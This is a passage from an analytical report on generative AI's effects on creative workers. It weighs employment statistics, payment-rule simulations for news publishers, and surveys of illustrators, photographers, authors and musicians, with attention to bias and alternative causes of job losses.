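Paying for originality therefore makes payments more unequal. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.748 to 0.885, and about 380 of the 1,103 publishers lose all their income from the marketplace. Mobius and colleagues point out that these publishers would have no reason to join. Established news organisations' share of payments rises from 42 percent to between 46 and 50 percent, but a few large ones receive most of the increase. The share of one of these rises from 0.6 to 4.7 percent.

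An equal split is also biased, because it dilutes payment for the reporting that other publishers copy most. An average of 35 publishers carried each news fact, compared with about 6 for each comment, so a publisher with an exclusive story might receive a thirty-fifth of its value, while the publisher of a columnist's opinion would keep a larger share.

The first-publication rule depends on identifying who published first, which is often unclear. Only a third of the established publishers' articles had an exact publication time. One specialised information site ranked 95th under the equal split and 4th under the first-publication rule, probably because its articles carried misleadingly early times. The rule also can't distinguish a newsroom that found a story from one that copied it and published sooner. Because the study used a single heavily covered event and a pool of arbitrary size, its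 results show how shares might change but not how much any publisher would earn.

Under both rules the money goes to publishers. A freelance reporter who sold the story for a fee would receive a share of the money only if the contract provided for one.

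## Employment statistics and surveys of creative workers

Sales and payment records cover one marketplace or service at a time. Official statistics cover whole occupations and industries, so they can show whether the losses on freelance platforms and image sites add up to lower pay or fewer jobs across the economy. Surveys include many people whom official statistics miss, but their results depend on who chooses to answer.

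### Artists' pay and hours up to 2024

Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, compared American artistic occupations with high and low AI exposure from 2017 to 2024. The *Journal of Cultural Economics* published the study in 2026. The exposure score is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could plausibly do or help with. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, gives these examples:

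| Occupation | AI exposure |
|---|---|
| Music directors and composers | 0.70 |
| Special effects artists and animators | 0.54 |
| Disc jockeys, art directors, producers and directors | About 0.50 |
| Craft artists and choreographers | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Actors | 0.18 |
| Dancers | 0.04 |

In this ranking, artists who perform with their bodies are the least exposed. *GenAI and Creative Labor* (2026) notes, however, that people long thought creative work would resist automation because it depends on human judgement and expression.

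The scores depend heavily on the definition of exposure. Under Siddiq and Zhang's stricter definition, for example, music production scored zero. Neither score is designed to measure what image and song generators can do. A high score also doesn't show whether AI replaces people or helps them. In *Potential occupational exposure to artificial intelligence across selected cultural industries in Canada*, Mehdi, Allen and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both how exposed each occupation is and how far AI could complement it.

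Makridis used a version of difference-in-differences that gives a separate estimate for each year. The data came mainly from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which collects wages and job counts from employers and leaves out the self-employed, and from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The survey asks households, so it includes freelancers, and Makridis considers it the better source for artists.

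| Outcome | Data | More exposed artists compared with less exposed ones |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | Employers | Slightly higher, but not distinguishable from zero |
| Number of jobs | Employers | Weaker growth in 2023 in some versions of the analysis |
| Earnings, including freelancers' | Households | Modest rise in 2023 that partly faded in 2024 |
| Hours worked | Households | Rose from 2022 and stayed higher through 2024 |

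Makridis interprets these results as an early change in how artists spend their time, with no clear harm to their earnings so far. Gallup polling supports this interpretation. About one in four artists used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were more likely than others to use it to generate ideas. Makridis also found that artists who adopted AI earned slightly more, but called this only "somewhat positive" because the margins of error were large, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Post-ChatGPT* (2026). Artists who were already doing well may have been quicker to adopt AI.

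Workers outside the arts have also had small gains in earnings. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared occupations across the whole economy and found that earnings rose after ChatGPT's release in those highly exposed to large language models.

The rise in hours is weaker evidence about AI. It began in 2022, but ChatGPT was released on November 30 of that year, so ChatGPT can't explain the first year of the increase. Longer hours are also not necessarily good news. If an artist works 5 percent more hours and earns 2 percent more, hourly pay falls by about 3 percent.

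The pandemic also complicates the comparison because it closed theatres in 2020, and dancers and actors, the artists least exposed to AI, depend on live audiences. Their jobs could have grown quickly as theatres reopened, which would make job growth in the more exposed occupations look weak in 2023 even if AI had no effect.

### How average pay can hide losses

Average pay can rise when lower-paid workers lose their jobs, just as the average budget on a freelance platform can rise when the cheapest jobs disappear. If a design studio lays off half its juniors, its average pay goes up even if nobody gets a raise. The weaker job growth that Makridis found for 2023 may therefore be a warning sign, even though average pay held up.

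An occupation's average earnings are also a poor guide to how earnings are distributed among its members. Composers' average earnings could stay the same while a few film composers earn more and people who write music for advertisements earn less.

The household survey also assigns people to the occupation of their main job. An office worker who earns $800 a year from songs, or a teacher who publishes novels, is therefore not counted as an artist. As a result, the statistics on artists miss much of the long tail and much of the side income that AI might affect.

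Finally, the data end in 2024. On Upwork, the losses in exposed occupations were larger in the year to March 2026 than over the whole period.

### More than 200,000 fewer jobs in creative industries

More recent job counts look much worse. *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026) reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, including about 50,000 in the last year. Media employment has fallen this much for this long only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

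Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of the industry's total. Written publishing lost more than 70,000. Broadcasting, streaming and graphic design also lost jobs after steadier years, while in-person entertainment grew.

These figures are compatible with Makridis's results. Politano counts jobs by industry, which includes a film studio's accountants and drivers but leaves out a graphic designer who works for a bank. Industry counts also normally come from employers' payrolls, which omit freelancers. Makridis compared artists with one another, so the estimates would not show a loss that affected composers and dancers equally.

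Politano considers the contrast between digital media and live entertainment perhaps the clearest sign of AI's influence. But several other causes would produce the same contrast. Producers can film a series in another country, but a concert has to take place where the audience is. Social media takes viewers and advertising from broadcasters and magazines more than it takes audiences from theatres.

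The table sets out the main alternatives and how well each fits the losses.

| Cause | How it reduces jobs | Fit with the losses |
|---|---|---|
| End of the streaming boom | Services that ordered many series to win subscribers now order fewer | Explains why film and television lost most, but not the losses in publishing |
| Offshoring | Producers move work to cheaper countries | Fits film and some design work |
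| Lower advertising budgets and the shift to social media | Publishers and broadcasters lose revenue | Fits publishing and broadcasting |
| Higher interest rates | Borrowing to finance productions costs more | Fits the start of the decline better than its continuation |
| Mergers between studios | Merged companies cut duplicate jobs | Fits film and television |

The timing of the job losses only partly matches the changes in interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5 percent in July 2023, and the losses began around the same time. But they continued after it started cutting the rate in September 2024. The strikes by writers and actors that stopped much of Hollywood's work for part of 2023 also can't explain losses in 2026 on their own.

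The steady pace of the losses is a reason to doubt that AI caused most of them. Creative industries have lost about 50,000 jobs a year throughout, although generative AI was far less capable in 2023 than in 2026. Video tools were still crude when film jobs began to disappear. Politano reports that losses have sped up in recent months, which would fit a growing effect of AI, but a few months is too short to be sure.

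Job losses in publishing are hard to attribute to AI. AI can write much of what publishers sell, but newspapers and magazines had been cutting jobs for decades before it could. The downturn in graphic design is more suggestive of an AI effect because it followed a stable period. But falling budgets could have caused it, and design kept nearly all of its share of job posts on Upwork.

Employers' statements are little help because, as Politano notes, media companies are reluctant to discuss their use of AI for fear of a public backlash and out of a wish to protect their copyrights. American law does not grant copyright in material that AI generates without enough human authorship.

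Job advertisements are more encouraging. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) reports that postings for creative professionals in the United States rose between two counts six months apart, and that more of them asked for AI skills. Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, so it benefits from this conclusion. Seasonal hiring could also affect a comparison over six months, and advertisements can increase while employment falls if people change jobs more often or companies lay off some workers and recruit others.

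### What illustrators report

Statistics rarely record why a client stopped commissioning work, so several professional bodies have asked their members. Britain's Association of Illustrators surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. The fullest account of the survey is the Beijing News (新京报) article *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), which draws on a report in the trade magazine The Bookseller.

| Experience | Share of respondents |
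|---|---|
| Lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% (32% in 2025) |
| Earned less from illustration in the past 12 months | More than half |
| Received AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had to copy, alter or redraw AI images | 36% |
| Faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Had to deliver work faster | 27% |

Of those whose income fell, 22 percent lost more than half of it. The association also asked those who knew they had lost work to AI how much money this had cost them over 12 months. Among those who could give a figure, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more, four in ten at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. Even if everyone who had lost work could give a figure, only about 11 percent of all respondents would have reported losing £10,000 or more. A few illustrators therefore account for much of the money lost.

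The association's report warns against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, because a weak economy and years of shrinking creative budgets have also hurt them. An illustrator quoted in Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* described the same problems: "Budgets are cut, agencies have lost contracts, and publications have closed."

The table's answers about receiving or redrawing AI images are better evidence than its answers about losing work to AI, because illustrators see the images and the requests themselves. When a client stops calling, an illustrator often has to guess why. The client may have used AI, hired someone cheaper or cancelled the project.

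The 36 percent who worked from AI images also show a change in hired work, in which the client generates the idea and pays a person to fix or finish it. This keeps some illustrators in work but leaves them less room to offer a style that others can't match, so it resembles commoditisation of their labour more than replacement.

The rise from 32 to 46 percent is partly a result of how the question was worded. If the association asked whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI, someone who lost a single job in 2024 would count in both years. In a fixed group, the share could never fall, and a rise from 32 to 46 percent would mean that about a fifth of those who had not yet lost work lost some for the first time. That would still be a large change in one year, but it would not mean that 46 percent lost work in 2026.

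### Who answers a survey

People who have lost work have more reason to answer a survey about losing work. If they are three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the share of respondents who have lost work would be 46 percent when the true share is 22 percent. With 549 respondents, the margin of error from chance is only about 4 percentage points, so the error from uneven response could be far larger.

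The Association of Illustrators invited illustrators to answer its survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, whether or not AI had affected them, which may have reduced selection bias. It also told them that it would use the data in campaigning and in talks with government, and that more responses would strengthen the evidence. This gave illustrators who wanted political action an additional reason to respond.

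Comparing three surveys on the use of AI shows how much recruitment matters. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026), in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, mostly through the first author's social media contacts. They checked portfolios or other evidence that the artists recruited online were professionals. May (2026), in *The state of the creative industry 2026*, describes a survey of 882 creative professionals by the design magazine Creative Boom. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports the answers of 1,033 creatives surveyed by Envato, which sells design templates and AI tools.

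| Survey | Use of AI | Opinion of AI or gain from it |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 15% ever use it in their work | 99% dislike it |
| Creative Boom | 86% use it in their work | 10% think its overall effect on the industry is positive |
| Envato | 58% use it every day | One in four report any financial benefit |

The surveys covered different professions and used different questions, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 15 and 86 percent. Artists who refuse to use AI seem to have been much more likely to answer the first survey. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their survey, which they presented as a study of AI's effects at work, may have attracted people with strong negative views.

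Envato has the opposite interest because it sells AI tools, which makes its finding that only a quarter of creatives have gained financially more convincing. More than half of its respondents don't tell clients that they use AI, perhaps because they fear clients would ask for a lower fee.

In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 54 percent of artists said AI had reduced their income and 43 percent gave a neutral answer, while 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. The income and opportunity figures can differ because an artist who loses a possible client doesn't lose income if other clients fill the time. Some artists saw benefits, including an illustrator who reported gaining customers who wanted handmade work, though this benefit depends on finding such buyers. Another illustrator said that publishing clients forbade AI while advertising clients were less strict.

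### Photographers, authors and translators

A survey by the Association of Photographers, another British body, shows that losing work to AI does not necessarily mean earning less. Fifty-eight percent of photographers surveyed said they had lost work to generative AI, yet respondents' income rose by 10 percent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Photographers might have raised their prices or found other clients. Those who had given up the profession were probably no longer members, so the survey would have missed them. Only about 600 of an estimated 3,000 members answered.

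In the association's earlier surveys, the share of respondents who had lost work rose from 30 percent in September 2024 to 58 percent by February 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years*. To cause the whole rise, AI would have had to take work from many photographers for the first time within five months. A change in who answered the surveys is at least as likely to explain part of it.

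Photographers reported an average loss of £35,000 a year, 142 percent more than in January 2025, which implies an earlier average of about £14,500. A few commercial photographers who lost large advertising contracts can raise such averages a great deal, and the averages also depend on guesses about what clients would have paid.

Creators' organisations have combined surveys like these in a report called *Brave New World?*, which covers about 10,000 people. Creative Boom lists the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians and the performers' union Equity among the bodies behind it. A larger total reduces the error due to chance, but it doesn't correct for bias if the people who answered each survey were more worried than those who didn't.

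In a University of Cambridge survey of published British novelists, 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85 percent expected it to do so in future (*Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*). One reason was the loss of other work that supports novel writing. A novelist who also writes marketing copy can lose that income while their novels sell as well as before. Lower fees for hired work could therefore reduce the number of people who can afford to write novels, even if readers never buy an AI book.

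In a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British union for writers, illustrators and translators, a third of translators and a quarter of illustrators said they had lost work to AI, according to The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems*. Translators were also the most likely to use AI, at 37 percent. The society sent the survey to its 12,500 members and to other authors, and downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators* (2024) puts the number of responses at nearly 800, a response rate of at most about 6 percent. The finding that translators lost work more often than illustrators is more credible than the exact shares, because translation was also the most exposed kind of work on Upwork.

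### Independent musicians

Surveys are most useful for the long tail, which official statistics largely miss. Ditto Music, which distributes independent musicians' songs to streaming services, surveyed 5,039 musicians in 112 countries. *74% Of Musicians Earned Under $1K, 82% Can't Afford to Tour* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 74 percent had earned less than $1,000 from music in the previous year. Only 22 percent considered music their full-time job, and 64 percent had a job outside the industry. A household survey would probably classify many of them under another occupation.

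Streaming was their largest source of income and live music the second largest. But 82 percent said they could not afford to tour, so few could make up for weak recording income with concerts the way the bands in Krueger's account did.

AI is unlikely to be the main reason most independent musicians earn so little. If AI tracks took 3 percent of a streaming pool, the top of Deezer's estimate, a musician who earned $1,000 from it would lose $30. Ditto's survey measures what these musicians earn, but not how their earnings have changed since generative AI arrived. Ditto's customers are independent musicians, so the results don't cover stars with record contracts. The answers came from 112 countries, including 929 from South Africa, and $1,000 buys more in some of these countries than in others.

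Of the musicians surveyed, 47 percent used AI, mostly for mixing, mastering (the final adjustment of a recording's sound) and vocal tuning. These uses lower the cost of making a good recording without replacing the song or the singer. Use rose with age, from 24 percent of Gen Z to 74 percent of those over 55. Older musicians may have more money for tools, or younger ones may object to them more strongly.

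### Established and less established creators

Surveys seldom report results by income, but a few compare other groups of creators. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, 60 percent of respondents who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 percent of the others. The overall figure was 46 percent, which implies that about 42 percent of respondents placed themselves in such a group. Marginalised respondents may be more likely to be new to illustration or to have less secure clients, but the published figures don't show whether either factor explains the gap.

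Access to AI may also favour people with money and experience. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports that over half of creatives in another 2026 survey used AI, and that adoption was higher among those who could "afford to take the risk". In experiments, AI usually helped weaker creators most, but the researchers gave it to participants for free. If established creators adopt it sooner, the earnings gap could widen even though the tool helps beginners more. Althoff and Reichardt's model likewise predicts that AI will narrow earnings gaps less once adoption has a cost.

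Creative Boom's survey is one of the few to give results by seniority, but for burnout, not pay. In the previous 12 months, 77 percent of mid-career creatives had experienced burnout, compared with 74 percent of early-career creatives and 59 percent of founders and studio leaders. May suggests that founders have more control over their workload and clients.

None of these surveys can measure what has happened to stars. The top 1 percent of 549 illustrators is five or six people, so the top earners' estimated share of income can change greatly if one very successful illustrator doesn't respond.
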